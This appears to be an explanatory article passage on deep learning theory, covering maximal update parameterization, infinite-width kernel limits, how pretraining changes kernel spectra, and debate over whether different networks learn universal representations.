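Measurements describe only the networks that someone trained, and extending them to other networks raises the question of whether they are robust across varied experiments. Researchers also have to decide what to measure. Simon and colleagues caution that most large-scale statistics of a network follow no simple law, or do not seem to until someone plots them against the right quantity. For example, the sharpness of a network looks arbitrary until it is compared with $2/\eta$, a threshold derived from gradient descent on a parabola.

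### Where toy models are still needed

Developers cannot afford to train their largest models many times to find the best learning rate. Under standard settings, the best learning rate falls as a transformer gets wider, so a rate chosen on a small model can be wrong for a large one. Theory of infinitely wide networks led to maximal update parameterization, which scales the starting weights and learning rates with width so that features keep changing at any size. In transformers trained on Wikipedia text, the best learning rate under this method stayed nearly the same across widths, so developers can find it on a small model and use it on a large one.

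In the Imbue interview, Simon compares this to testing a scale model of a bridge. Engineers can't build the Golden Gate Bridge ten times to see which design stands up, and a small bridge is informative only if they know which quantities to preserve. The evidence for an untested size is indirect confirmation, so its strength depends on whether the result still holds when the theory's false assumptions are changed. One clearly important assumption is that the width goes to infinity. In real networks the width is much smaller than the number of training examples, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not fully explain why the recipe works so well.

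When Vyas and colleagues fixed the training set at 4,000 images and widened the network, its performance first improved and then declined toward that of the infinite-width kernel. A researcher who measured only the narrower networks would have expected further improvement. The infinite-width theorem implies that any network that outperforms its infinite-width kernel must eventually get worse as it is widened. With more training data, the decline may begin only at widths too large to train in practice.

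That prediction depends on the lazy scaling of the weights, and the theorem does not apply under rich scaling. Simon and colleagues' discretization hypothesis is that finite networks are best understood as approximations to infinite ones. So a finite network that outperforms its lazy limit does not refute the hypothesis, because the rich limit may be the right comparison.

Generalized cross-validation predicts a kernel model's test error but doesn't explain it. To find out why kernels from pretrained networks do better, Wei and colleagues split the scaling exponent of the error into two parts. One measures how fast the eigenvalues fall, and the other measures how well the leading components line up with the target. For a ResNet-34 on photographs in 100 categories, the parts before pretraining were 0.482 and $-0.466$, which add up to 0.016, and the measured exponent was 0.014. After pretraining,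 the parts were 0.257 and $-0.128$, which add up to 0.128, and the measured exponent was 0.124.

Pretraining made the eigenvalues fall more slowly, so the data occupied more dimensions, but it improved the alignment with the target by much more. Many researchers had supposed that pretraining helps by reducing data to fewer dimensions, and measuring test error alone could not have shown that this was wrong.

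### The debate over universal behavior

Simon and colleagues argue that behavior shared by many different networks should depend mainly on what those networks have in common, and should therefore be simpler to describe than any single network. They point to three kinds of similarity. Convolutional networks and transformers perform about equally well on images when researchers match their data, computation and training recipes. Images, sounds and texts share statistical patterns such as power laws. Networks with different starting weights, architectures and training objectives often develop similar internal representations.

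Image generators with different architectures produced nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. As language models improve, their internal representations grow more similar to those of vision models. Toy models partly explain these similarities. In random-feature models, averaging over many random neurons produces similar representations, and in deep linear networks, theorists have proved that the randomness of small-batch training can produce them.

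Simon and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not know how widely representations converge, and a 2026 study found that the apparent convergence depends crucially on how researchers measure similarity. Networks may also agree because they learned from similar data, which Simon and colleagues suspect is much of the explanation. The shared feature is real, unlike a toy model's false assumption, but it limits what the agreement can show about networks trained on different data.

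Networks can behave alike for different reasons, as power-law scaling and grokking show. Similarity between networks is therefore a good reason to look for a common explanation, but it does not guarantee one.

In the blog post *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a skeptical reader responding to the claim that a scientific theory of deep learning is coming argues that the infinitely wide kernel limit is not how neural networks learn, because it leaves out feature learning. The writer gives more credit to the work on infinitely wide networks that do learn features, which led to maximal update parameterization. The writer had thought of that recipe as one researcher's achievement, but now sees it as part of a tradition whose predictions practitioners have confirmed.

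The writer still considers the strong form of the claim "far from established". Such a theory would have to explain why gradient descent finds solutions that work on new data, why particular architectures succeed, and which features a network will learn. Simon and colleagues do not claim to have that theory yet. They expect building up to large language models to take considerable time, but hope theories of individual parts, such as how to set the learning rate, will be useful before then.
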